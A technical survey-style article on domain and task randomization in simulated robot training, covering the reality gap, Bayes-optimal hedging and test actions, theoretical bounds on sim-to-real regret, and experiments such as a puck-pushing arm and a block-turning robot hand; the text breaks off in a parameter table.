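# Domain and task randomization, and whether it trains agents to hedge

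## What domain randomization and task randomization are

Domain randomization trains robots and other agents in simulation while varying the simulator's settings, such as how slippery a table is or how much an object weighs. The settings change from one practice run to the next, so the agent can't rely on a single version of the world. Task randomization varies the task itself, so the agent practises many goals or games instead of one. Roboticists use domain randomization to get controllers trained in simulation to work on physical machines, and other researchers use task randomization to train agents that can handle new tasks. Both methods have produced agents that seem to adjust partway through an attempt, experiment, and move cautiously, though nobody programmed them to.

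### Trial and error in a simulator

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. It trains a *policy*, a rule that turns what an agent observes into actions. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a policy that made a robot arm push a puck to a marked spot on a table. Training was divided into *episodes*, separate attempts that each began from a reset and lasted 100 decisions, or about four seconds. At every decision, the policy, a neural network, took in 52 numbers describing the arm and the puck and put out seven joint angles for the arm to move towards. It then received a *reward* of 0 if the puck was close enough to its target and −1 if it was not. The training algorithm adjusted the network's weights to increase the total reward, averaged over many episodes. Without being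 shown how to push, the policy learned moves such as pressing on one side of the puck to tip it before sliding it into place.

Each policy in the study needed about 100 million decisions of practice. On a physical arm, that would take about 46 days of uninterrupted pushing, and a half-trained policy can break things. A simulator, a program that computes how bodies move and collide, produced the same amount of experience in about eight hours on a 100-core cluster.

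But simulators get the physics wrong. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, traces the errors to omitted physical effects, badly estimated parameters and the division of time into discrete steps. A simulator that underestimates friction, for instance, can lead to motor commands too weak to move the real robot. Many simulators also ignore delay. They advance only once the policy has returned an action, whereas a physical arm keeps moving while the policy computes (Lee, 2026, lecture notes, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*).

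Roboticists call the mismatch between simulation and reality the *reality gap*. Reinforcement learning tends to widen it, because training reinforces whatever scores well in the simulator, including motions that work only because of flaws in the simulated physics. The older remedy, system identification, involves measuring the real machine and tuning the simulator until the two agree. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, call this time-consuming and error-prone, and note that even a well-tuned simulator leaves out effects such as wear and the play between gears.

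### Changing how the world works

Instead of correcting the simulator's errors, domain randomization trains the agent across a range of settings that its users hope is wide enough to include the real ones. The simulator randomly chooses new physics or appearance settings for each episode. Peng and colleagues randomized 95 parameters of the puck task.

| Quantity | Range in training | When the simulator draws it |
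|---|---|---|
| Mass of each link of the arm | 0.25 to 4 times the default | once per episode |
| Mass of the puck | 0.1 to 0.4 kg (the real puck: about 0.2 kg) | once per episode |
| Friction of the puck | 0.1 to 5 | once per episode |
| Delay between actions | 0.04 s plus a random extra that averages 1 to 8 milliseconds | the extra at every step, its average once per episode |
| Sensor noise | random error of 5% of each reading's usual spread | every step |

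A fact about the current episode that affects the outcome but that the agent does not observe, such as the friction, is a *hidden parameter*. The set of conditions and tasks that training can present, together with the probability of each, is the *training distribution*. Training now maximizes an average over that distribution:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi,\mu)}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big]\Big]$$

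$\mu$ stands for the physics of one episode, $\rho$ for the distribution from which the simulator draws it, $\tau$ for the course of an episode under the policy $\pi$, and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$. The inner average is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective in one fixed world, and domain randomization adds the outer average. Because the objective is an average, a policy can score well while failing in rare conditions, and it earns no extra reward for being the best possible policy in any one condition.

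Muratore and colleagues suggest interpreting $\rho$ as uncertainty. The engineer does not know the real friction exactly, so the agent trains without knowing it either. This uncertainty need not be large. The usual procedure, described in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), is to calibrate the simulator as closely as possible to the real machine before adding randomization. Peng and colleagues calibrated little and relied on wide randomization ranges.

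### Changing what the agent should achieve

Task randomization draws the goal, the game or the whole world afresh from a large set. The puck study contains a small case of it, since each episode had its own random target position on the table. The policy received that position as an extra input, which makes it a goal-conditioned policy: an operator can ask for a new target without retraining anything. Lee writes the training objective as another average, this time over goals $g$:

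$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{g\sim p_{\text{train}}}\big[J(\pi;g)\big]$$

He also warns that a policy performs most reliably on goals that training covered well and can fail abruptly on other goals.

Domain randomization varies the conditions of a task, like the weather on a commute, while task randomization varies the task itself, like a taxi driver's destination. Both fit in a contextual Markov decision process, a formal model of step-by-step decisions in which each episode comes with a context. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) explains that the context can change the reward when training on many goals, and the dynamics or images when training for transfer to real robots. The definition in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) allows the context to be either visible to the agent or hidden from it.

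The puck policy received its goal as an input but not the physics parameters. This arrangement is common but not required, and it means the agent can explore to learn about the physics but has nothing to learn about the goal. Some training varies tasks and environments together. DeepMind's XLand agents, for example, practised generated games in generated three-dimensional worlds, which makes it harder to tell which kind of variation produced a given habit.

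### From random images to random physics

The idea is older than deep learning. Muratore and colleagues credit Jakobi and colleagues with arguably the first transfer of a controller from simulation to a robot, achieved in 1995 by adding random noise to the simulated sensors and motors. Recent work differs by altering the simulator's own parameters.

Domain randomization began with images. In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a drone to avoid collisions using single camera pictures. It trained entirely in nine virtual hallways with random wall textures, lighting and furniture, many of them unlike any real corridor. In two university buildings, the real drone then flew about 27 and 14 metres, on average, between collisions. The training therefore transferred to real buildings, but these flights cannot isolate the effect of randomization because the controller used for comparison came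 from the same randomized simulator. A second test isolates it better. Sadeghi and Levine compared how well several networks marked the free space in 620 real photographs. The network trained on randomized hallways beat one trained on a realistic reconstruction of a hallway in one of the photographed buildings.

Tobin and colleagues took the same approach to finding objects on a table. They trained a network on simulated images with crude random colours and patterns on every surface, hoping it would treat a real photograph as one more variation. On 480 real images, the network located simple shapes to within about 1.5 cm on average, and a robot using it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell sharply when they trained with fewer than 1,000 textures.

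Randomized physics reached real robots at about the same time. In *Reinforcement Learning for Pivoting Task*, Antonova, Cruciani and colleagues (2017) taught a two-fingered gripper to swing a tool to a chosen angle by loosening and tightening its hold. They added up to 10% random delay to the simulated movements and 10% noise to the friction values, and the policy then worked on a real Baxter robot, including on an object it had not trained with. Peng and colleagues used much wider ranges, and OpenAI later trained a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers under randomized physics. The method is now routine, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) calls it the dominant remedy for the reality gap.

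Randomizing colour is different from randomizing friction, however. A cube's colour doesn't affect where the cube is, so a network does best to ignore it, and training on random colours teaches it to. Friction affects how hard to push, so a policy that ignores it will push too hard on some tables and too gently on others.

### Why memory matters

A policy needs memory to adjust to friction within an episode. Suppose the arm pushes the puck and it slides further than expected. The table must be slippery or the puck light, and neither will change before the episode ends, so the next push should be softer. A policy that sees only the current state of the arm and puck cannot make this adjustment, because the evidence is in how the puck responded to an earlier push. A *memory policy*, which carries information from earlier steps through a recurrent network or a transformer, can. *Implicit adaptation*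 is a change in the policy's behaviour within an episode as evidence about hidden parameters builds up, while the network's weights stay fixed.

This works only because the friction stays constant during the episode. Drawing the physics once per episode is the most common practice, though Muratore and colleagues note that it lacks a rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing at every step would make training noisier and would also break the simulation. In their example, resizing each cube in a stack separately between steps makes the cubes lose contact or overlap. The puck study's delay falls between these two approaches, since each individual delay is unpredictable but the average stays constant for the episode, and an agent with memory could infer that average.

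In *Preparing for the Unknown*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017) used separate networks for acting and for inferring the physics. The first network received the state and the true physics, and learned to act well for any physics in the range. The second learned to predict the physics from the last few states and actions, and its predictions then replaced the true values. At first, the combined system did much worse than the policy with the true values. The predictor had trained only on motion from a policy that knew the true physics, so one bad prediction led to unfamiliar motion and then to worse predictions. After three to five more rounds of training that included the predictor's own mistakes, the pair performed nearly as well as the policy with the true values. All the experiments were in simulation, on tasks such as balancing pendulums and hopping.

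Peng and colleagues dropped the separate predictor because someone has to choose in advance which parameters it predicts, and they may be the wrong ones for the real world. They gave the policy a recurrent layer instead, and the policy had to learn from the reward what to store about the physics. Only a second network, which estimated how well the policy was doing during training, received the true physics. On the real arm, the policy with memory succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, against 67% of 12 trials for a memoryless policy trained with the same randomization. This suggests that memory helps, but the trials were few, and a success rate cannot show whether the memory held anything like an estimate of friction. Lee also cautions that memory helps only if the history contains informative measurements and training teaches the policy to use them.

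### Hedging and general-purpose means

*Hedging* is acting in a way that works acceptably under several possibilities. It takes three forms. A *robust compromise* is one way of acting that is tolerable in every condition and best in few or none, such as driving on all-season tyres when the road may or may not be icy. *Information gathering* is taking a *test action*, an action chosen because its result reveals a hidden parameter. For example, a driver might brake lightly on an empty stretch of road to feel whether the wheels grip. *Option keeping* is staying in, or moving to, a position from which many goals can still be reached, such as a lane that leads to both of the next two exits when the passenger has not yet said which to take.

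Two of these choices are available in the puck task. The arm can use one medium push that is roughly right for most tables, or it can nudge the puck, watch how far it goes and then push properly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) makes much the same distinction between policies that are insensitive to the physical parameters and policies that detect them and react. Keeping options open by holding the puck in the middle of the table would help only if the target appeared late, and here it is visible from the start.

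A *general-purpose means* is something useful for many different goals, such as information, tools, resources or open options. A full tank is one for the driver, because it helps wherever the driver is going. An agent that sought such things under almost any assignment would be much harder to predict from its assignment, which is why the topic interests people well outside robotics. Hedging does not by itself involve general-purpose means. An agent that makes the all-season push acquires nothing, and learning that this puck slides easily helps only with this puck on this table.

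Domain randomization keeps the goal fixed, so it can most directly favour ways of coping with uncertain conditions. Task randomization varies the goals, so an agent might do better in most episodes by first collecting whatever is useful for all of them, or it might do better by going straight for a goal it can already see. Watching an agent rarely shows why it behaves as it does. A slow push could be a compromise across frictions or the effect of a penalty on fast movement, and a light first touch could be a test or just poor aim. Which forms of hedging and which general-purpose means does varied training produce, and which experiments can distinguish them from behaviour that only looks the same?

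## What theory says about the best policy when conditions are hidden

Averaging over many conditions rewards caution in some cases and experimentation in others, and decision theory can predict which. Because the theory assumes that training finds the best possible policy, it describes what varied training rewards, which may differ from what a particular network learns.

### From a hidden parameter to a belief

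Because the agent doesn't observe the friction or the mass, the policy that maximizes average reward over the training distribution has only the episode so far to go on. It is a function of the history $h_t=(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t)$ of states and actions:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\big[V_\mu^{\pi}\big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)$$

Here $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns when the physics is $\mu$, and $\rho$ is again the training distribution.

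In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues model this as a latent Markov decision process, in which each episode takes place in one decision process from a set and the agent doesn't know which. If the agent could see everything that matters, the current state would be enough to choose the best action. Hiding $\mu$ makes the task partially observed, so the best policy generally depends on past observations and actions.

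The agent doesn't need to store the whole history. Besides the current state, it needs only a *belief*, the probability of each possible $\mu$ given the episode so far. The belief starts out equal to $\rho$, and Bayes' rule updates it after every step:

$$b_{t+1}(\mu)=\frac{b_t(\mu)\,P_\mu(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{\mu'}b_t(\mu')\,P_{\mu'}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}$$

$P_\mu(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ is the probability of the observed next state if the physics is $\mu$. When a gentle push sends the puck a long way, low values of friction become more probable.

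The best achievable reward from state $s$ with belief $b$ then satisfies

$$V_t(s,b)=\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a)+V_{t+1}(s',b')\,\big]$$

where $s'$ and $b'$ are the next state and the next belief. An action affects both terms. It earns some reward now, and it changes what the agent will believe when it next has to choose. A test action may earn nothing in the first term and still be the best choice because of the second. No bonus for curiosity appears in the equation, so information is worth only the reward that it makes possible later. A policy that solves the equation is Bayes-optimal. A network need not calculate any probabilities to behave like one, as long as its memory keeps the distinctions that matter for later choices.

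### A fast grip, a slow grip and a test

Suppose a robot has to lift an object that may be rough or slippery, and it cannot see which. A fast grip gives a reward of 10 on a rough object and −10 on a slippery one. A slow grip gives 4 on either. The robot can also touch the object first, which reveals the surface but lowers the reward by 1, and then use the better grip.

| Policy | Rough object | Slippery object | Average if both are equally likely |
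|---|---|---|---|
| Fast grip | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Slow grip | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Test, then the better grip | 9 | 3 | 6 |

If a fraction $p$ of the objects in training are rough, the three averages are

$$\text{fast}=20p-10,\qquad \text{slow}=4,\qquad \text{test}=3+6p$$

Testing beats the slow grip when $3+6p>4$, that is, when $p>1/6$, and beats the fast grip when $3+6p>20p-10$, that is, when $p<13/14$. Outside that range testing is not worthwhile, because the robot would almost always end up using the same grip anyway, slow below 1/6 and fast above 13/14. All three behaviours come from the same objective and payoffs, and only the training distribution differs. Someone who saw only the slow grip could not tell whether the robot had learned a general habit of caution or had trained mostly on slippery objects.

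An agent that knew the surface would never touch the object first, because the test yields 9 instead of 10 on a rough object and 3 instead of 4 on a slippery one. Blending policies trained separately on each surface would therefore not produce a test.

Real tests are rarely perfect. If the touch gives the right answer 90% of the time and the surfaces are equally likely, a "rough" result raises the belief in a rough surface from 0.5 to 0.9. A fast grip is then worth 8 on average. After a "slippery" result, the slow grip is still worth 4. The two results are equally common, so testing is worth 6 on average, or 5 after subtracting the penalty for the test. At 80% accuracy, testing is worth 4 after the penalty, the same as gripping slowly without a test. Sensor noise can therefore make the best policy cautious instead of experimental, even if the task stays the same.

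Longer episodes favour testing. If the robot grips the same object $k$ times, testing once at the start earns $k(4+6p)-1$ and always using the slow grip earns $4k$, so testing is better when $p>1/(6k)$. With 20 grips, testing is better even if only one object in 100 is rough. The robot could also use a fast grip as the test and switch to slow grips if it feels the object slip. Compared with that plan, a separate touch lowers the reward by 1 but avoids a loss of 14 when the object is slippery, so it is the better way to start when $p<13/14$, for any $k$.

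These figures assume the policy has memory. Without memory, the robot can use the result of the touch only if it stays visible. If it doesn't, and the odds are equal, the best choice is the slow grip, at 4 per grip. Removing memory then changes the best policy from gathering information to making a robust compromise, even though the objective and the training distribution are the same.

Keeping options open requires a different set-up, in which evidence arrives without a test. Suppose a camera will identify the surface after a short wait that reduces the return by 0.5, and the robot can hover over the object with both grips still available. If the surfaces are equally likely, hovering has an expected return of 6.5, which is higher than that of the touch. The robot keeps its options open only between two ways of lifting one object. Its goal is the same in every episode, whereas theorems about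 power-seeking concern goals that vary.

### Average, worst-case and tail-risk objectives

The average is not the only objective available to an engineer. A worst-case objective scores a policy by the condition in which it does worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu}\ V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Robust adversarial training approximates this by training a second agent to disturb the first and rewarding the second when the first does badly. A tail-risk objective lies between the worst case and the average, because it averages only over the worst-scoring episodes, such as the worst 10%. EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues published in 2016, does this by simulating many episodes under varied physics and updating the policy only on the worst of them.

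The objectives choose differently in the grip example. The table assumes equal odds of rough and slippery.

| Objective | Slow grip | Test first | Form of hedging that wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 4 | 6 | information gathering |
| Average of the worst 80% of episodes | 4 | 5.25 | information gathering |
| Average of the worst 10% of episodes | 4 | 3 | robust compromise |
| Worst surface | 4 | 3 | robust compromise |
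| Largest loss against the best policy for the surface (lower is better) | 6 | 1 | information gathering |

The two policies tie when the tail-risk objective counts the worst 60% of episodes. With a smaller share, the slow grip wins. Under the worst-case objective, the slow grip scores $4k$ against $4k-1$ at any episode length, because the worst surface is the slippery one, where knowing the surface doesn't help. But if the slow grip lost 10 on rough objects, testing would have the best worst case. A worst-case objective therefore favours a robust compromise when a tolerable one exists, and can favour testing when none does.

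The final row measures regret, the shortfall from what an agent that knew the surface would have earned. It is also a worst-case measure, but it favours testing because a policy that always grips slowly gives up 6 in reward on every rough object. Whether planning for the worst case leads to caution therefore depends on whether the engineer measures the worst case by reward or by regret.

Maximizing average reward involves no aversion to risk. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents care only about expected return, so they are indifferent between a guaranteed 4 and a gamble that averages 4. They are also neutral about ambiguity, meaning that they act in new situations as if they knew the odds. When the study changed the meta-training (training across many tasks) that produces such agents, the new agents were sensitive to both risk and ambiguity in simple decision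 experiments. If a robot trained on average reward moves slowly, this may be because slow movement scores better on average, so cautious movement alone does not show that the robot is averse to risk.

Some methods add pessimism explicitly. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) states that domain randomization offers no safety guarantee at deployment, and describes SPiDR, a 2025 method that adds a penalty to the training cost. The penalty grows as the randomized simulators' predictions of what will happen next diverge. The method provides guarantees for the conditions its users assumed. The penalty could also discourage experiments, since a test action is informative precisely when the simulators predict different results.

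### How much can the randomized policy lose in the real world?

Chen and colleagues use regret to measure the *simulation-to-reality gap*. Let $\mathcal{M}^*$ be the real world, treated as one more decision process. The gap is the reward of the best policy for $\mathcal{M}^*$ minus the reward that the randomized policy earns there:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*}-V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$$

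The theorems rest on strong assumptions. Training must find the exact optimum of the average objective, with memory allowed, and one of the simulators must match reality exactly. In every simulator, the agent must also be able to get from any state to any other within $D$ steps on average if it chooses its route well. This last condition fails, for example, when an arm knocks the only object off the table and can learn nothing useful from its mistake. Without the condition, the gap can be as large as the number of steps $H$ in an episode, which is the maximum when the reward per step is at most 1.

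| Set of simulators | Further assumption | Bound on the total gap, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ simulators, all distinct | any two differ by at least $\delta$ in the effect of some action in some state | proportional to $DM^3/\delta^4$, times powers of the logarithm of $H$ |
| $M$ simulators, possibly very similar | none | $D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$ |
| infinitely many | performance varies smoothly near the real world, and training sometimes lands there | grows roughly with $\sqrt{H}$, divided by the probability of landing near the real world |

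In the first two cases, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. If $H$ rises from 100 to 10,000, a hundredfold increase, a total that grows with $\sqrt{H}$ becomes only about ten times larger. Similarly, in the grip example, testing once loses 1 however many grips follow, while always gripping slowly loses 6 on every grip of a rough object. A policy without memory cannot work out which simulator it is in, so in the worst case its loss keeps growing in proportion to $H$. Chen and colleagues conclude that the guarantee needs both randomization and memory. They also show that no policy can do much better than $\sqrt{H}$ in general, because every policy loses at least about $\sqrt{DMH}$ on some set of simulators.

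The proofs bound the trained policy's loss indirectly, by comparing it with a constructed policy that would do well in every simulator. Suppose the constructed policy loses at most $C$ in each of $M$ simulators. Its average loss is then at most $C$. The trained policy has the best average reward, so its average loss is also at most $C$, and its losses across all the simulators add up to at most $MC$. No loss is negative, so its loss in any one simulator, including the one that matches reality, is at most $MC$. In the grip example, testing first loses 1 on each of the two surfaces, so the trained policy can lose at most 2 on either.

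When the simulators are distinct, the constructed policy starts by experimenting. It visits the states and actions that best separate the candidates, eliminates simulators that fit the results poorly, and then follows the best policy for the one that remains. The theorem shows that the policy trained with domain randomization scores nearly as well, but not that it also experiments. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that they know nothing about their optimal policy except that it is optimal.

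The bounds are also loose for ordinary robot training. With ten simulators, $D=1$ and a constant of 1, the second bound is below the trivial limit of $H$ only if episodes last at least about 12,000 steps, whereas an episode of the puck task lasted 100. If each of that study's 95 randomized parameters took only two values, there would be about $4\times10^{28}$ simulators. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) reduces the first bound's dependence on $H$ from a cubed logarithm to a plain logarithm, but the bound still grows with the cube of the number of simulators.

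The third bound is closer to practice because it allows continuous ranges. Wider ranges are more likely to include the real robot, but they leave less probability near it, and halving that probability doubles the main term of the bound. If performance does not vary smoothly near the real world, the gap can again be as large as $H$, even when the simulators have a simple mathematical structure. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, add that, to their knowledge, every known bound on the gap needs a finite set of actions, although motor voltages vary continuously.

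### Whether training finds the best policy

The optimal policy is a poor guide to how a trained agent will behave if training doesn't reach that policy. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does, using problems small enough to solve exactly. Earlier theoretical work had argued that an agent with memory, fully trained across a distribution of tasks, must be Bayes-optimal. The team trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks, each 20 steps long. A two-armed bandit is like a pair of slot machines with unknown payouts. The player must weigh learning more about the less familiar machine against the immediate reward of playing the one that has paid better so far. Each simulated episode drew new payouts, as domain randomization draws new friction.

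The trained networks could be compared with the exact solution. On prediction tasks, they gave nearly the same probabilities as the Bayes-optimal predictor, and on the bandits they earned nearly the same reward as the optimal player. All ten networks trained for each task ended up close to the same solution.

The researchers also compared what the agents stored. For a bandit with win-or-lose payouts, an optimal player needs to remember only the number of wins and losses on each machine. The researchers trained small networks to translate one agent's memory into the other's, and checked whether the translated memory led to the same choices. The optimal agent reproduced the trained agent's behaviour well, but the reverse translation was less accurate. The researchers suspect that the trained agents stored more than they needed. For example, the coin flips heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads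 call for the same prediction, but the agents may have stored them differently.

This is good evidence that ordinary gradient training can produce optimal experimenting when the hidden facts are one or two numbers. Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it, and they say either condition may fail in more complex tasks. They also gave their agents enough memory, and networks with too little could not act optimally. For a robot hand with dozens of hidden parameters, nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal policy to compare with the trained one, so a shortfall could go unnoticed. The trained policy might, for example, leave out the test action.

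Most proofs about training itself are for linear quadratic control, a problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic in both. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) proves that gradient training reaches the global optimum of the randomized objective if the sampled systems are similar enough. It contrasts this with a setting in which the physics changes independently at every step, where the best controller is robust only in an average sense. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) proves convergence for controllers that respond to a limited window of the past, with an objective that averages over a finite sample of systems. These controllers are closer to the memory policies that roboticists train, but the systems are still linear.

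In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) study how efficiently domain randomization uses data when the system must be estimated from measurements. With a suitable sampling distribution, the extra control cost from not knowing the true system shrinks at the best possible rate as data accumulates. Certainty equivalence, which designs the controller as though the best estimate were correct, achieves the same rate. So with plenty of data, randomizing around the estimate does little harm but doesn't improve the rate. Robust control, which guards against every system that is plausible given the data, did better with little data because it could stabilize a poorly known system, though it may be too conservative. Designing for the worst case can therefore also lower the average cost when uncertainty is large.

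### Limited training and conditions outside the distribution

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that limited training can also create partial observability, even when the agent sees everything. In their example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters in a new zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure, or it can look through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn the training zoos' maps perfectly, so standard reinforcement learning teaches it to rely on maps. In a new zoo, however, it may misread the map. Unless it reads at least 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is better, even though it was the worse choice in every training zoo.

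Ghosh and colleagues formalize this as an *epistemic POMDP*. After training, many possible worlds are still consistent with the agent's experience, and a new episode is like a draw from those worlds in which the agent isn't told which one it got. They prove that the policy with the highest expected reward in this problem also has the highest expected reward in the real test, provided that the designer's prior over possible worlds is correct. Such a policy generally needs memory, and it may take actions that are suboptimal in every possible world, such as the touch in the grip example. Because the test is a single episode, the best policy should explore only as much as raises expected reward within that episode, unlike methods that explore thoroughly to learn a task over many episodes.

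In one experiment, an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture. It lost one point for each wrong guess and could keep guessing until it was right. A standard agent learned one answer per training picture. When it misjudged a new picture, it gave the same wrong answer over and over. Two variants did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first error, and the other ruled out each wrong label and tried the next most likely. All three performed equally well in training, so the designers could not have used training reward to predict whether their agent would recover from a mistake.

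Adding randomness to actions is not a general solution, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in that situation. Without memory, the best policy in the guessing task guesses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, so a label four times as likely gets only twice as many guesses. Ghosh and colleagues proved that generic ways of encouraging randomness can fail badly. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalizes each for differing from a combination of all four. On four video games with 200 training levels each, LEEP beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. They describe LEEP as a crude approximation to the ideal.

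Domain randomization supplies many more worlds than 200 levels do, but it still leaves some out. In the grip example, a third surface might feel rough to a light touch but become slippery under load. If training never included that surface, the robot's initial belief gives it a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise that probability. The touch indicates a rough object, so the robot grips fast and loses 11, when a slow grip might have lost nothing. The test touch makes the outcome worse here because it leaves the robot wrongly confident that the object is rough. It is even less clear what a real network would do, because average reward on the training distribution doesn't constrain actions in situations that training never produces. Two networks with identical scores can therefore act quite differently there.

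Xu and Tran trained a controller without randomization or noise to swing a pendulum upright by moving a cart. It succeeded in simulation, but on the laboratory cart its commands jumped between −10 and +10 volts in under 0.05 seconds, and the cart's plastic wheels broke within about two seconds. Xu and Tran suspect that signal noise and errors in the model caused the failure. Their later controller, which worked in all their hardware trials, was trained with parameters randomized over gradually widening ranges. It also smoothed the motor commands, so its success can't be attributed to randomization alone.

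Measurements from the real system can help choose better ranges before training. Fickinger and colleagues analyse a method that takes recorded motion from the real robot and fits a bell-shaped distribution over simulator settings, choosing the one under which the recordings are most probable. They prove that, with enough data, this distribution converges to the true settings. Their assumptions include bounded ranges, physics that varies continuously with the settings, and recordings that no other distribution of settings could have produced. The theorems do not bound the reward of a policy trained on the fitted distribution.

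The requirement about recordings matters most for hedging. If the recorded robot used only slow grips, which earn the same reward on every surface, its data may contain no information about friction. Fickinger and colleagues show that the fit then approaches a set of distributions that explain the data equally well. Some of these may be narrow and wrong, and a policy trained on one of them would have little reason to test. When the recordings are informative, the fitted range shrinks around the truth, and testing loses its value because little uncertainty remains. In the grip example, if more than 13/14 of the training objects are rough, the robot does best by gripping fast without touching the object first.

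Another response is to let the policy stop. *Learning When to Stop* shows that, for agents that copy an expert, even unlimited demonstrations cannot determine the right action in states the demonstrations never reach. Its method keeps a small set of alternative policies that all fit the training data and halts as soon as one of them would act differently from the policy in control. In the paper's example, a car trained on dry roads should pull over in a blizzard. The guarantee limits losses before the halt, however much the physics changes, but it requires recordings of the expert's path in the new conditions. Domain randomization normally has no such recordings, and its policies can stop only if the designer provides a stopping action.

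## Robot experiments that remove or widen the randomization

The simplest way to find out what randomization does for a robot is to train a policy with and without it and run both versions on the robot. Peng and colleagues did this with their puck-pushing arm, and a team at OpenAI did it a year later with a robot hand. In 2019, OpenAI instead had an algorithm widen the randomization ranges for as long as the policy kept performing well. All these experiments count successes, so they measure how well a policy handled a real robot, but they provide much less evidence about whether it did so by compromising, by testing or by keeping its options open.

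### The puck arm with and without randomization

Besides the mass and friction of the puck, Peng and colleagues randomized the damping of each joint (0.2 to 20 times its default), the strength of the arm's low-level controller (0.5 to 2 times) and the height of the table, which varied by 4 cm. They compared four policies, all trained entirely in simulation. Two had no memory, and one of these was trained without randomization. The third received its last eight states and actions, about a third of a second of history. The fourth had a recurrent layer, which can carry information from the whole episode.

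| Policy | Randomized training | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent memory | yes | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions | yes | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory | yes | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory | no | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The simulated tests used randomized physics for every policy, including the one that had trained without it.

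The last two rows isolate the effect of randomization. The same kind of memoryless network succeeded in 8 of 12 real trials when trained with randomization and in none of 10 when trained without it. If randomization made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 600 experiments. The evidence that memory helps is weaker, because chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the one between the recurrent policy and its memoryless counterpart about one time in ten. The puck study also had no recurrent policy trained without randomization, so it can't show whether memory helps only when the physics varies.

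The policy with a short history nearly matched the recurrent one in simulation but trailed it by 19 points on the real arm. A third of a second of history may be too short to push the puck and see how far it slides, although nobody tested that explanation.

Peng and colleagues also retrained the recurrent policy with one quantity at a time left unrandomized, and ran each version on the real arm. Success dropped from 89% to 64% when the masses of the arm's links were fixed, to 48% when the puck's friction was fixed, to 29% when the time between actions was fixed, and to 25% when the sensor noise was left out. Each version had 12 to 27 trials, so the order of the two lowest is uncertain, but both are far below 89%.

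A policy can use a test action to estimate friction but not to predict the next sensor error, because the simulator redraws the noise at every step. It can only tolerate the noise, for example by averaging several readings in its memory or by avoiding moves that need an exact position. Much of the benefit of randomization for this arm was therefore probably tolerance of noisy and badly timed signals, though learning how slippery the table was could help as well.

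In a last test, the researchers stuck a bag of potato chips to the bottom of the puck, which reduced the friction and made the contact with the table uneven. The recurrent policy still succeeded 91% of the time.

### OpenAI's block-turning hand

A hand is much harder to simulate than an arm pushing a puck, because several fingers touch the object at once and any of them can slip. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial robot hand with five fingers and 24 joints, moved by 20 pairs of motor-driven tendons. A block lies on the palm, and the policy has to turn it to a randomly chosen orientation. When the block is within about 23 degrees of the target, a new random target appears. The trial ends when the hand drops the block, goes 80 seconds without reaching a target, or reaches 50 targets. The score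 is the number of targets reached.

The policy makes about 12 decisions a second. Cameras track the fingertips and the block, and the policy receives their positions and the remaining rotation. The team left out the hand's touch sensors because their readings depend on conditions such as air pressure and temperature, which the simulator would have modeled incorrectly.

At each step the reward is

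$$r_t=d_t-d_{t+1}$$

where $d_t$ is the angle between the block's current orientation and the target. The policy also gets 5 points for each target it reaches and loses 20 if it drops the block. The step rewards add up to the total angle turned, so even a half-turn earns only a little over 3 points. A drop costs as much as four target bonuses, and it also ends the episode, with all the bonuses still to come. This reward would teach a policy to hold the block securely even in a single, fixed simulator, so careful handling by itself says little about the effect of randomization.

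The simulator drew these physical settings at the start of every episode and kept them fixed until it ended:

| Quantity | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Dimensions of the block | 0.95 to 1.05 times the default |
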